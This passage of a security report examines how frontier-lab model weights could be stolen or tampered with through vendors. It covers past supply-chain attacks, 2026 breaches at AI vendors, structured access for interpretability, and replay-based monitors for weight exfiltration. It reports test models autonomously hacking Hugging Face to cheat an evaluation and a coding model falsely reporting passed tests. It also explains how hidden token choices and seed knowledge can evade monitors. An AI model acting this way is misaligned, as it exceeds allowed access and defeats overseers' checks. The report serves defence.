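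The LiteLLM attackers could collect credentials from anyone who installed the package, but only a few organisations hold the weights of a frontier model. An attacker who wants weights is therefore more likely to choose a particular lab and study its suppliers. The SolarWinds attackers were similarly selective, hacking fewer than 1% of the customers who had downloaded the backdoor.

An attack can also be harder to discover when the vendor has few customers. One of Codecov's 29,000 customers found the altered script after two months. If an interpretability vendor had only three customers, each would have to be almost 10,000 times as likely to check the software as Codecov's average customer for discovery to be expected as quickly. A lab can achieve this by checking every update automatically, but it can't rely on a stranger to notice the problem first, as users of XZ and LiteLLM could.

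The most important difference is that a lab can't revoke stolen weights. The Codecov attack exposed the key that the software company HashiCorp used to sign its releases. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2021-12* (2021) reports that within a week of Codecov's announcement, the company had revoked the key, issued a new one and re-signed its existing releases. HashiCorp found no evidence that anyone had misused the old key. If a thief copies a model, the lab can train a new one, but the thief's copy will still work.

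This makes early detection less useful against weight theft than against password theft. It still helps if the thief has a storage key but hasn't yet used it. It also helps against tampering, because a lab that finds an altered model can restore a clean copy.

### Which defences would have worked

Developers have responded to these attacks with several kinds of checks. One is a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product and their versions. It doesn't show whether those components are safe, so it would not have stopped any of the six attacks, but it can speed up the response. LiteLLM's notice included scripts that search the records of every build job for the two malicious versions. A customer with an up-to-date bill of materials could have looked for those versions there, even if another package had installed LiteLLM. The list might not include a script like Codecov's,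 which customers downloaded afresh each time.

The other main defences can stop an attack:

- Pinning means that a customer installs only an exact file that it has already chosen, which it identifies by its hash.
- A reproducible build gives exactly the same file each time from the same source code, so that anyone can rebuild a program and compare.
- Signed provenance is a signed record of the source code and build system that produced a file.
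- Network isolation blocks connections except those that the customer has approved.

The table shows which attacks each would probably have stopped if the companies involved had used it properly.

| Attack | Pinning | Reproducible builds | Signed provenance | Network isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Codecov | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PyTorch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it covers DNS |
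| XZ Utils | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Salesloft Drift | No | No | No | No |
| LiteLLM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

#### Pinning and waiting

The LiteLLM attack is the clearest evidence for pinning. Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the program and its components, were safe because the image specified exact versions. LiteLLM itself could have avoided the attack by pinning Trivy to a hash. Pinning it to a tag might not have helped, because the attackers had compromised almost all the tags for Trivy's GitHub add-on.

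Pinning works best when other people discover an attack before the customer next upgrades. If a customer upgrades once at a random moment every 30 days, the chance of hitting a 40-minute window is

40 / (30 × 24 × 60) ≈ 0.09%.

A build system that installs the latest version every half hour is certain to install any compromised release that stays available for longer than that. Pinning to a fixed version would only have delayed the problem in the SolarWinds attack. For more than five months after the last infected releases, a customer could have chosen one of them, confirmed that its hash was correct and kept using it.

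Dholakia and Jaff also plan a cooldown, a waiting period before LiteLLM adopts a new version of a package. A seven-day wait would have kept the malicious Trivy release out of LiteLLM's build system on 24 March, because the release was only five days old. The same wait would have protected users from the PyTorch package, but not from the SolarWinds backdoor, which went unnoticed for months.

Waiting also delays security fixes. After the SolarWinds attack, CISA recommended installing Orion updates within 48 hours of release. A lab could reasonably apply urgent fixes at once and wait on updates that only add features. However, waiting helps only if others use the new version in the meantime, and a tool built for one lab has no other users.

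#### Rebuilding from source

A reproducible build could have exposed the SolarWinds attack because the source code was clean and the finished program wasn't. Anyone who rebuilt Orion on an uncompromised machine would have got a different file. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and compares the results. If each environment had a 5% chance of being under an attacker's control, and these chances were independent, the chance that an attacker controlled all three would be

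0.05³ = 0.0125%,

or 1 in 8,000. The real figure could be much higher, because a dishonest administrator or a shared piece of software might affect all three.

The same comparison works against LiteLLM's malicious versions. The company audited 20 earlier releases on PyPI by comparing each one with the code in its repository, and all of them matched. Codecov's script needed no build, so customers could compare it directly with the published copy.

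Rebuilding XZ from its release files would have reproduced the backdoor without exposing it, but comparing those files with the repository would have revealed the extra code. Jia Tan could have responded by adding that code to the repository too, where other developers would at least have had a chance to notice it.

Most vendors don't publish their source code, so a lab would have to ask for it in the contract. The lab could then build the inference server itself and avoid relying on the vendor's build system. It would still have to review the code, because building it in-house wouldn't remove anything malicious already in the source.

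#### Signatures and provenance

An ordinary signature shows who approved a file. This did not help against the SolarWinds and XZ attacks, because the attackers' code carried genuine signatures. Provenance also records how the file was made. It would have exposed the malicious LiteLLM packages, which the attackers uploaded outside the official build system. Dholakia and Jaff have chosen a signing tool called Cosign for this purpose. They want customers to be able to recognise a false release even if an attacker has stolen the password for publishing it.

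A provenance record would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack. It would have correctly listed the official build system and the clean source code, but would not have shown that another program had swapped a file during the build. In the XZ attack, a rule that every release must be generated automatically from the public repository would have excluded the part that Jia Tan added separately, but not anything malicious in the repository.

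Customers also need to know that they have the right key. LiteLLM recommends that they fetch its public key from a fixed version of its code, identified by a hash, because checking by release tag is safe only if nobody can move the tag. The private key needs more protection. HashiCorp's signing key was exposed because it was in the environment where Codecov's script ran. An attacker with that key could have signed false releases that passed customers' checks.

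#### Isolation

Network isolation is the only one of these defences known to have protected SolarWinds customers who had already installed the backdoor. It works even when nobody has recognised the malicious code, so it suits a tool that runs next to model weights, which may already have been stolen by the time anyone finds the code.

The PyTorch package sent its data through DNS lookups, which some networks allow even when they block other traffic. The address that received data from LiteLLM's users looked like the company's own, so a person reviewing connections might have approved it, but a list of exact permitted addresses would have blocked it. Such a list would also have stopped Codecov's altered script from sending data to a server outside Codecov's own systems. Blocking logins from the internet would have kept outsiders away from the XZ backdoor, but not an attacker already inside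 the network.

A lab can run an interpretability tool on machines with no internet connection and let results out only through a system that its own staff control. The vendor's analysis of large activation recordings would also have to run inside the lab.

Isolation also helps within a build system. LiteLLM is separating its tests, security scans and publishing so that a compromised scanner can't read the publishing passwords. It is also replacing permanent passwords with short-lived ones. A lab could likewise keep the key to its weight storage out of any job that runs a vendor's tool.

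None of the four defences would have stopped the Drift attack, because the attackers used valid tokens to access an online service and altered no software. The customers could have limited what each token allowed, accepted it only from Drift's own servers, and watched for unusually large downloads. A lab that gives a vendor's dashboard a token can do the same and set the limits before the vendor connects.

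## AI vendors breached or misconfigured in 2026

In October 2026, intruders twice broke into Fireworks AI, which hosts AI models for other businesses. They reached incomplete models belonging to some of its customers. This is the closest public case to the theft of a lab's weights through a vendor's systems, but Fireworks is not an interpretability vendor, and no public report connects the break-ins to a frontier lab's weights.

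### Two intrusions at Fireworks

Fireworks runs open models and sells access to them. It has more than 10,000 customers, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Customers can also train and evaluate models on its platform, so Fireworks stores some of their datasets, models and keys.

On 6 October Fireworks discovered that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the intruder used them to read environment variables in the evaluation jobs of a limited number of customers. Some of these variables contained keys and tokens that the customers had stored as secrets. The attackers who breached Codecov in 2021 collected the same kind of data. In its first bulletin, Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference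 traffic (the requests to a running model and its answers).

The second intrusion began at one of Fireworks' suppliers, a cloud provider that hosted its research and development machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October. The next day the intruder used the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and run a program there, which exposed more customer data. The breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to an unnamed source in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story.

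The development machines either held customer data or had access to it. An interpretability vendor could easily have the same weakness, because its researchers need real recordings to test new tools. A lab that checks only the vendor's customer-facing machines would miss the copies on the research machines.

Fireworks disclosed the wider damage on 9 November, after an investigation with Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The investigation found that the first intrusion affected account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models".

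Fireworks' phrase doesn't make clear what the intruder got. David takes it to mean incomplete model weights, while 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese summary of the update, describes the weights of *unfinished* models. An unfinished model, saved partway through training, can be a complete set of files that runs. Incomplete weights may have pieces missing, and would usually be worth much less unless the rest is a public model that the thief can download.

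Fireworks first said it had no evidence of access to models, then reported a month later that models were among the data affected. The first statement may have been accurate at the time, since investigators had only begun to look, but its value depended on which records they had checked. If a vendor doesn't log who reads model files, an investigation may find no evidence of theft no matter how many files a thief has copied. A lab that receives such a statement should ask what the vendor logs and how far back the records go.

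David added in mid-November that Fireworks had not said how the intruder first obtained its internal credentials. Until a vendor knows this, replacing the credentials may not help for long, because the intruder may be able to steal the new ones the same way.

Fireworks attributes the activity to a financially motivated group that practises "LLMjacking", stealing access to AI models and reselling it while the victim pays for the computing. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) points out that this attribution is Fireworks' own claim. Claims Journal adds that Fireworks did not say who was responsible for the second intrusion. Google's threat researchers and its security subsidiary Mandiant described LLMjacking on 2 November. Greig reports that they had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of $1 million at some organisations.

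If Fireworks is right about the motive, the thieves mainly wanted keys to sell and may have found the models by chance. This makes the case less reassuring for a lab, because people who were probably not looking for weights still reached some. A state agency looking for weights would have had more reason to search thoroughly and avoid detection.

According to 杨, Fireworks detected the second intrusion on the day it happened and saw no successful break-ins to its customer-facing systems after 25 October. It replaced credentials, removed unnecessary permissions and isolated parts of its network. It also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading their datasets for training and batch jobs, which run many requests together. These precautions were sensible but interrupted customers' work. A lab that relies on a vendor to monitor a deployed model needs a plan for running the model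 safely, or stopping it, if the vendor has to shut the monitoring down.

### Uber

Uber had built a cloud environment for a vendor to use. On 7 October, an intruder used the vendor's valid credentials to read drivers' licence data there. Bot Mutiny reports that the news site TechCrunch identified the vendor as Fireworks.

Early notices in three US states listed about 7,870 people. The total later rose to 150,000, and the stolen data included names, addresses and driver's licence numbers (Arghire, 2026, *Uber Data Breach Impacts 150,000 People*).

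David reports that Uber's alerts never went off. That is unsurprising if they were designed mainly to detect unrecognised users, because the intruder had a login that Uber had issued or approved. An alert based on behaviour is more likely to catch such an intruder. If a vendor normally reads a few hundred records a day and then reads 150,000, the volume is suspicious whoever is logged in. This test is weaker for interpretability work because legitimate recordings are so large.

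Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials on 6 October, the intruder read Uber's data on 7 October, and the vendor told Uber on 9 October. Uber then cut its data connections with the vendor. It might have prevented the theft if it had heard on 6 October.

A lab could require vendors to report a suspected compromise within hours, before they know which customers it affects. Some of these reports would be false alarms, but pausing a debugging job for a day does a lab far less harm than having a model stolen. The lab can restore the vendor's access once the vendor has checked its systems.

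### Notion

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to serve open models to its users and also sent it conversations with Notion's AI assistant to categorize for a feature called Insights. The intruders reached some of these conversations. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says that fewer than 1% of workspaces (the shared areas where teams use Notion) were affected, and that most of the transcripts had no label showing who had written them.

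Fireworks first contacted Notion on the evening of 2 November, nine days after the second intrusion and almost four weeks after it discovered the first. At that point the affected data appeared to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted everything it had stored with Fireworks on 4 November. Fireworks warned on 6 November that customer data might be involved, and confirmed the final dataset on 8 November.

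Notion acted quickly once it knew, but deleting the data could not remove copies the intruders had already made. It also had to rely on Fireworks to find out what the intruders had taken, and the answer changed within four days. A lab that keeps activations or saved models on a vendor's machines would depend on the vendor in the same way.

The case also shows the limits of a promise not to keep data. According to 杨, Fireworks' inference service retains nothing by default, and Fireworks found no sign that prompts or answers had leaked from it. Notion's transcripts were still exposed, probably because the sorting job used stored data rather than live requests. Training a sparse autoencoder also requires stored recordings, so a vendor's "zero retention" policy for live traffic would not cover the most important data.

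### Cursor and the altered Claude Code extension

The attack on the coding tool Cursor went furthest. It began with read access to some files and ended with malicious code available to Cursor's users. Cursor describes the steps in *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November.

Cursor had given Fireworks an access key to a storage area the two companies used to share data. An attacker obtained the key from Fireworks and copied records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025. The records came from customers whose settings allowed Cursor to train models on their work, and a small number still contained passwords and keys.

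The attacker used these to get into some of the online services Cursor's staff use. There they found archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials. One credential gave them write access to a cache of ready-to-download copies from which Cursor's marketplace supplied add-ons. On 29 October they put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache. Claude Code is a tool that writes and edits software, and the extension connects it to a code editor.

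The altered copies were available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received one. The malicious code tried to give the attacker a permanent remote login to each user's computer. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the code could not turn on the login service on most machines because that requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked. The code still added the attacker's key and sent out details of the machine.

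Anthropic had not published the altered copies, and the attacker did not exploit a flaw in its product. The extension remained unaltered on Open VSX, the public index it originally came from. Comparing the hash of each cached copy with that of the original, as a Codecov customer did with the altered script, would therefore have exposed the change.

The key that Fireworks lost gave read-only access to storage. Labs usually treat read access as safer than write access, and Hurel and colleagues rate it as safer for tampering. But in Cursor's case, the files contained the means to get write access elsewhere. Interpretability recordings carry a similar risk because researchers store the source text with the activations, as Goodfire did with Kimi K2 Thinking. If a lab records a model during real coding sessions, the recording will include any passwords in those sessions.

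Filtering the text helps less than it may seem to. Suppose that a vendor holds a million transcripts, that 1% of them contain a working credential, and that a filter catches 99% of those. The number that remains is

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 100,

and the attacker may need only one. Cursor estimates that the exposed records contained keys belonging to fewer than 0.01% of its customers. A lab can avoid the problem more reliably by giving vendors artificial text, though some faults only appear in real use.

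Cursor says its own monitoring detected the unauthorised activity, and that it then cancelled the vendor's key. The attacker still published the extension, which suggests that the cancellation came too late or was not enough, since the attacker had gained other keys by some point. Cursor last saw the attacker on 1 November, when it blocked them. It has since replaced every credential in use on its internal systems and, where possible, restricted where its suppliers' credentials work. That restriction is the most useful change for reducing vendor risk, because if the storage had accepted the original key only from Fireworks' own machines, the attacker would also have needed to control one of those machines.

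Like Fireworks, Cursor later had to expand its initial account. On the day of the attack, it identified one altered version of the extension and had no evidence of others, but two weeks later it listed two.

### Was it all one intrusion?

The incidents at Uber, Notion and Cursor all followed the first break-in at Fireworks, but David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three. The attack through the cloud provider on 24 October cannot explain the Uber incident, because the intruder read Uber's data on 7 October. Notion learned that its data was affected only after both intrusions, and Cursor has not publicly said when the attacker got its key.

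One group could have carried out all the attacks, or thieves could have sold the stolen keys to others. Greig reports that some LLMjacking groups specialise in gaining access, which they pass on to groups that resell it. The people who steal credentials from a lab's vendor may likewise have different skills and aims from the people who use them. A thief who doesn't know the value of a key to a lab's storage might still sell it to a buyer who recognises it.

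### Access to models and evaluation tools

An intruder can also misuse a model without copying its weights. In April 2026, unauthorised people used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. They could query the model, but there is no public report that they obtained its weights.

Unauthorized use of a model is easier to stop than theft of its weights, because the lab can close the account. It can still be serious when a lab limits who may use a model because of what the model can do. The list of approved users is then one of the main safeguards, and an intruder can bypass it with a single stolen login. Intruders can also save the model's answers and train an imitation on them.

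Braintrust, which sells tools for evaluating AI products, suffered a breach the following month. Evaluation companies are attractive targets even if they never hold a model, because their tools often store the keys they need to send test prompts to customers' AI services. Customers can limit the harm by giving each tool a separate key with a spending cap. With a cap of $500 a day, a thief who used a key for three days could run up a $1,500 bill, compared with more than $300,000 at the highest daily rate Google's researchers reported.

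### When the model is the attacker

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which supplies much of the industry. Fortune (2026) called the attack the first significant autonomous AI hack.

OpenAI says the models gained internet access during an evaluation called ExploitGym. They inferred that Hugging Face might have solutions or other material that would help them with the test, and looked for a way to get it. In one example, a model combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws to find a way to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers. The models were trying to cheat on the evaluation, and nobody had asked them to attack the company.

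OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity, and Hugging Face's team separately detected and stopped it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intrusion reached some internal datasets and credentials but that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models.

OpenAI later counted four accounts involved across four services, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). One belonged to a customer of Modal, which rents out computing power. Modal said that the flaw was in the customer's code and that its own infrastructure was not compromised. OpenAI also found a few cases in which models had used login details left exposed on other public services.

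Most vendor security aims to keep outsiders away from the model. A vendor that runs a capable model inside its own tool also has to keep the model away from its own credentials, its other clients' data and the internet. The risk is probably greatest when the vendor receives a version without safety training, or steers the model into behaviour that the lab has never tested. Network isolation helps here too, because it stops the model from contacting other companies' systems.

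Isolation has to include the data the vendor gives the model. If a recording server's settings contain a key to the vendor's storage, and the model can run commands on that server, the model may be able to find and use the key. A vendor can prevent this by running the model under an account without access to the settings and by keeping long-lived keys off the machine.

To avoid another leak, Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM 5.2, an open model, on its own machines, so the attacker's data and the credentials it contained never left the company. A vendor that pasted its logs into an outside AI service when investigating a breach could expose the same secrets a second time.

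### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to find a way into Anthropic. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports both companies' accounts. Cathedral said its agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages.

Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion. It said the agents had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

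The companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral acted properly, but they agree that outsiders got into business systems through a supplier's software. If Anthropic is right about what the agents reached, its separation between those systems and its models held. That is encouraging, because a lab uses too much ordinary business software to inspect all of it as closely as the tools that have access to model weights.

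Business systems still deserve attention because staff often share more in them than they should. The attacker at Cursor found more credentials in the company's support records. A lab's internal messages could contain a storage key, the name of a vendor's researcher or the date of a large transfer, any of which would help someone plan a theft of weights.

### What the intruders reached

The table covers the incidents whose effects the companies or journalists have described. A dash means that they did not report that kind of access.

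| Incident in 2026 | Weights | Use of a model | Credentials | Business or personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | – | Yes, through a contractor's access | – | – |
| Hugging Face, July | – | – | Some internal credentials | Some internal datasets |
| Fireworks AI, October | Incomplete models from a limited set of accounts | Resale was the suspected aim | Customers' keys and tokens | Billing records and customer datasets |
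| Uber, through its vendor, October | – | – | – | Details of about 150,000 drivers |
| Notion, through Fireworks | – | – | Any that users had typed into chats | AI chat transcripts |
| Cursor, through Fireworks, October | – | – | Customers' keys and internal credentials | Coding sessions, archived source code and support emails |
| Anthropic, by Cathedral, October | None, according to Anthropic | – | – | Salary records and messages, according to Cathedral; customer contact and account details, according to Anthropic |

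## Structured access: using internals without receiving the weights

Structured access means that a lab keeps the weights on its own machines and gives outsiders an interface that carries out only permitted operations.

Charnock and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Toby Shevlane among the proposals for structured access. The simplest interface takes questions and returns answers, which is too little for most interpretability work. In 2023 Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager examined what outside researchers would need from a fuller service. According to Hurel and colleagues, Bucknall and Trager distinguished sampling (getting outputs), inspection, fine-tuning and modification, and saw "little clarity" about which functions would help researchers most. Engineers have since built systems that offer all four on open models.

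### A working example on open models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a computing service funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs large open models for researchers who can't host them. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 among these models. Researchers write experiments with nnsight, a free programming library, and send them to the service.

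*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a researcher sends a smaller Llama model the words "The truth is the" and sets three of its internal numbers to 10. This reverses the meaning of the model's answer, for instance from "truth" to "lie".

In the 2024 design, nnsight turns these commands into a graph instead of running them on the researcher's computer. The graph lists the operations and the points in the model where each one reads or changes a value. NDIF's server receives the graph as text and runs the operations between the model's own steps. It then sends back only the values the researcher marked for saving.

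Running the calculation next to the weights also saves time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, a system that sends activations to the researcher's computer and waits for the changed versions. NDIF was much faster for experiments that changed activations, because it sent only the final measurements back over the network.

A lab can check a request more easily if it is a graph of known operations than if it is an ordinary program, which might copy the weights to a disk. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that Anthropic's internal tool Garçon lets researchers run any code they like, so each researcher needs a separate running copy of the model. If a later version of nnsight sent ordinary code, it would lose the security advantage of a graph unless the server confined the code in some other way.

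### What a closed model would require

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could adopt their system, NDIF, and still keep their weights secret. But NDIF serves open models, so it doesn't need to keep their weights secret, and a lab that does would have to change several parts of the design.

Researchers who use nnsight first download a skeleton of the model, which shows its structure without its weights. For a closed model, this would reveal the architecture. The lab could instead give the vendor a list of access points with neutral names, such as "residual stream, point 12".

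NDIF also lets users work with a copy of the model's parameters, so that one researcher's changes don't affect another's experiment. This protects the shared model from tampering, but the copy is just as useful to a thief. To prevent theft, a lab would have to remove every operation that reads weights and restrict which values a vendor can set, because someone who chooses a block's inputs and sees its outputs may be able to work out its weights.

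The list of operations also needs to be short, because each additional operation gives an attacker another chance to find a flaw or to combine harmless steps into a harmful sequence. The library supports 217 basic operations, along with training loops and changes to weights.

For example, a lab's coding model might sometimes report that its tests passed when it never ran them. The lab hires a vendor, who suspects that one feature is responsible. A request could then go through these steps:

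1. The vendor submits an experiment. It asks the lab to run 10,000 transcripts, return the 20 strongest features for each token at one layer, and measure how the probability of the word "passed" changes when the suspected feature is turned down.
2. The lab's gateway checks that the vendor's login is current, that the contract covers this layer, and that every operation is on the approved list. It also calculates the size of the result. nnsight can already work out the dimensions of each value before an experiment runs, to help researchers find mistakes, and a lab could use the same calculation to reject oversized requests.
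3. The lab's server runs the experiment beside the weights, on a machine with no internet connection.
4. A separate machine rounds the numbers, checks their format and size, and discards anything that the request didn't mention.
5. The gateway records the request, the model version and a hash of the result in a log that the vendor can't alter.

The filter in step 4 has to run on a different machine from the experiment. Otherwise, a vendor that exploited a flaw to take over the experiment's machine could also switch off the filter.

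### Which tasks still work

How much interpretability work a vendor can still do without the weights depends on what the interface allows. Each column in the table adds to the one on its left. "Fixed measurements" are ones the lab has programmed. "Custom experiments" are the vendor's own but return only small results. "Training jobs" run inside the lab, and their outputs stay there.

| Task | Answers only | Fixed measurements | Custom experiments | Training jobs |
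|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reading known features | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steering with known features | No | If the lab offers it | Yes | Yes |
| Tracing causes inside the model | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training a feature dictionary | No | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | No | No | No | Yes |
| Editing weights | No | No | No | If the lab applies the edit |
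| Studying the weight files directly | No | No | No | No |

Structured access works well for tracing what causes a model's answer, because the results are small. In activation patching, a common method, researchers run the model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the other, and measure how the answer changes. Each test produces a single number. Testing every token of a 500-token prompt at every layer of a 60-layer model gives 30,000 numbers, or 60 kilobytes at two bytes each.

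A vendor that trains a feature dictionary, such as a sparse autoencoder, inside the lab may want to remove the finished dictionary from the lab. For a layer of width 8,192, a dictionary with 65,536 features contains about a billion numbers and takes up 2.1 gigabytes, only 0.2% of the size of a 1 TB model. However, the lab would find it hard to tell whether somebody had hidden other data among those numbers, so it has good reason to keep the dictionary in the lab along with the model weights.

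An existing interface lets customers fine-tune a model while the base model stays on the server. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* describes Tinker, a service that trains adapters for open models. The customer supplies examples and a formula for scoring the model's outputs, and tells the server when to calculate gradients and when to update the adapter. These few commands are enough for most common training methods. Redwood, an AI safety organisation that had early access to Tinker, notes that customers can download their adapters, but a lab could leave that command out.

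This arrangement protects the weights better than it protects the model's behaviour. A dishonest vendor could still use permitted commands to train a backdoor into the model, and Redwood says it is unclear whether anyone can prevent or detect this.

A vendor can sometimes specify an edit without seeing the weights. If it finds a direction v, scaled to length one, that causes an unwanted behaviour, the lab can remove that direction from the output of a weight matrix W by calculating

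W′ = W − vvᵀW.

The vendor supplies only v. The lab does the calculation, tests the result and keeps both versions. Methods that look for patterns in the weights themselves don't fit this scheme and would have to run inside the lab on the weight files.

Redwood considers interpretability the main kind of research that needs detailed access to a frontier model's weights. NDIF's example suggests that less interpretability research needs this access than Redwood's view implies. Vendors can also develop their tools on open models and bring only the finished versions to the lab.

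Labs may also want such interfaces for their own staff. Redwood guesses that 90% of frontier-lab researchers whose work involves fine-tuning run programs on machines that can read the weights. A lab that moved its staff to an interface could offer vendors a restricted version at little extra cost.

### An output budget

An output budget limits how much data a vendor can receive. In the coding example, the vendor asked for 20 features per token on 10,000 transcripts. If each feature takes six bytes (four to identify it and two for its strength) and each transcript has 500 tokens, the result comes to

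20 × 6 bytes × 500 × 10,000 = 600 MB.

Even if the vendor replaced every byte of the features with stolen weights, it would get 0.06% of a 1 TB model. Raw activations for the same transcripts, from one layer of width 8,192 at two bytes per number, would take up 82 GB, which is 8.2% of the model's size and 137 times the size of the features.

The budget has to cover all of a vendor's jobs together. A thief who compressed the weights to 1.15 bits each, as Brown and colleagues did with a small model, would need to take only 144 GB. At 600 MB a job, that would take 240 jobs, or about eight months at one a day. If the vendor exported raw activations for the same transcripts instead, two exports would be enough.

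Feature records also become large when they cover a lot of text. Goodfire recorded Kimi K2 Thinking on 3 billion tokens. Storing twenty features for each token would take 360 GB, two and a half times the size of the compressed model. But to name a feature, researchers need only its strongest examples. A list of the 20 strongest examples for each of 65,536 features takes up only 13 MB, at ten bytes per example.

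The lab can reduce the risk further by selecting the features with its own code instead of the vendor's, which could write anything into the 600 MB. A thief would then have to influence the features themselves, which is much harder.

Like other limits on outgoing data, a budget does little to protect short secrets such as storage keys, so the lab has to keep those off the machine that runs the experiment.

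### Limits and checks on what leaves the servers

An egress limit caps the data that can leave a protected environment. It works best on a separate device between the servers and the outside network, where an intruder on a server can't remove it. The limit also has to apply to the combined outbound data from all the servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. With a 1 TB model, each server would send only 100 MB.

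A lab can set a low limit on the output of a vendor's experiments but not on that of a public service, whose customers expect answers. An attacker who controls an inference server could hide weights in those answers. For instance, where two words would fit equally well, the server could choose one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. A customer working with the attacker would collect the answers and decode them.

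#### Replaying the model's answers

Rinberg and colleagues propose catching this by replaying a random sample of answers on a trusted server. Language models choose tokens partly at random, but the randomness comes from a number called a seed. If the lab records the seed, it can work out which token an uncompromised server should have chosen.

In one common method, the server adds a random offset to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If "big" scores 2.0 and "large" scores 1.9, and the seed gives them offsets of 0.3 and 0.6, the totals are 2.3 and 2.5, so the server should return "large". If it returned "big", the trusted server would detect the mismatch.

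Honest servers also produce a few mismatches, because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently from run to run. Rounding might reverse the order of two totals such as 2.500 and 2.501, but it is very unlikely to reverse 2.3 and 2.5. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, rounding left the choice open for only about 2% of tokens. An attacker who can choose between two acceptable tokens 2% of the time, and has no choice otherwise, can hide about 0.02 bits per token on average.

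The researchers tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 real chatbot prompts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing traffic without detection. If a service sent out about 1 TB a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of one day. Compressing the weights to 1.15 bits each would reduce this to about 29 days. A lab using the method would therefore have weeks, but perhaps not months, to notice the theft by other means.

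The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 1% for this result, but its list of contributions gives 0.01%. The difference matters because the method judges single tokens. If errors are independent, a 500-token answer from an honest server would contain at least one false alarm about 5% of the time at a rate of 0.01%, and about 99% of the time at a rate of 1%.

Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the trusted server can process the whole answer in one pass instead of producing it token by token. But the trusted server also holds the weights, so the lab has to protect it from the attacker who took over the first server. The method also depends on the attacker being unable to alter the logs, send data by another route or predict which answers the lab will check.

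#### Adding up weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues leave each lab to decide how many suspicious tokens should trigger an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, offer a rule that combines evidence from many answers. The monitor starts with a score of 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The number q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts.

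With q = 0.1 and λ = 2, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8 and an ordinary one multiplies it by 0.8. An honest server's score therefore stays the same on average. If an attacker makes half of the answers suspicious, the score grows by about 50% per answer and passes 200, the alarm threshold in the experiments, after about 13 answers. The full method averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of "suspicious". An honest server has at most a 1% chance of ever setting off the alarm, provided the prompts and software stay similar to those the lab used to estimate q.

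The researchers simulated 1,000 streams of 250 answers for each of four models. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor caught every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. It raised no false alarms.

An attacker who knows the seed can limit hidden data to places where two totals are almost tied, so that the choices look like rounding errors. This attack is slower but much harder to catch. At the highest rates tested, the monitor caught every stream from the two ordinary models. The other two were mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks. The monitor caught 1.7% of streams from one and none from the other. Kimi K2 Thinking is also a mixture-of-experts model, so the weak results could matter for large models. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that they tested too few models to attribute the weak detection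 to the design.

They also tried a simpler rule, which raises an alarm at the first token in the worst of Rinberg and colleagues' categories. It missed every attack by a server without the seed and raised a false alarm on every honest stream. Rinberg and colleagues had not recommended this rule, so the result doesn't test their whole proposal, but it does show the value of combining evidence.

Even the undetected attacks sent data out slowly. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need 38 trillion tokens to send out the compressed weights of a trillion-weight model, but only about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each, to send out a 256-bit key.

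#### Applying the checks to a vendor

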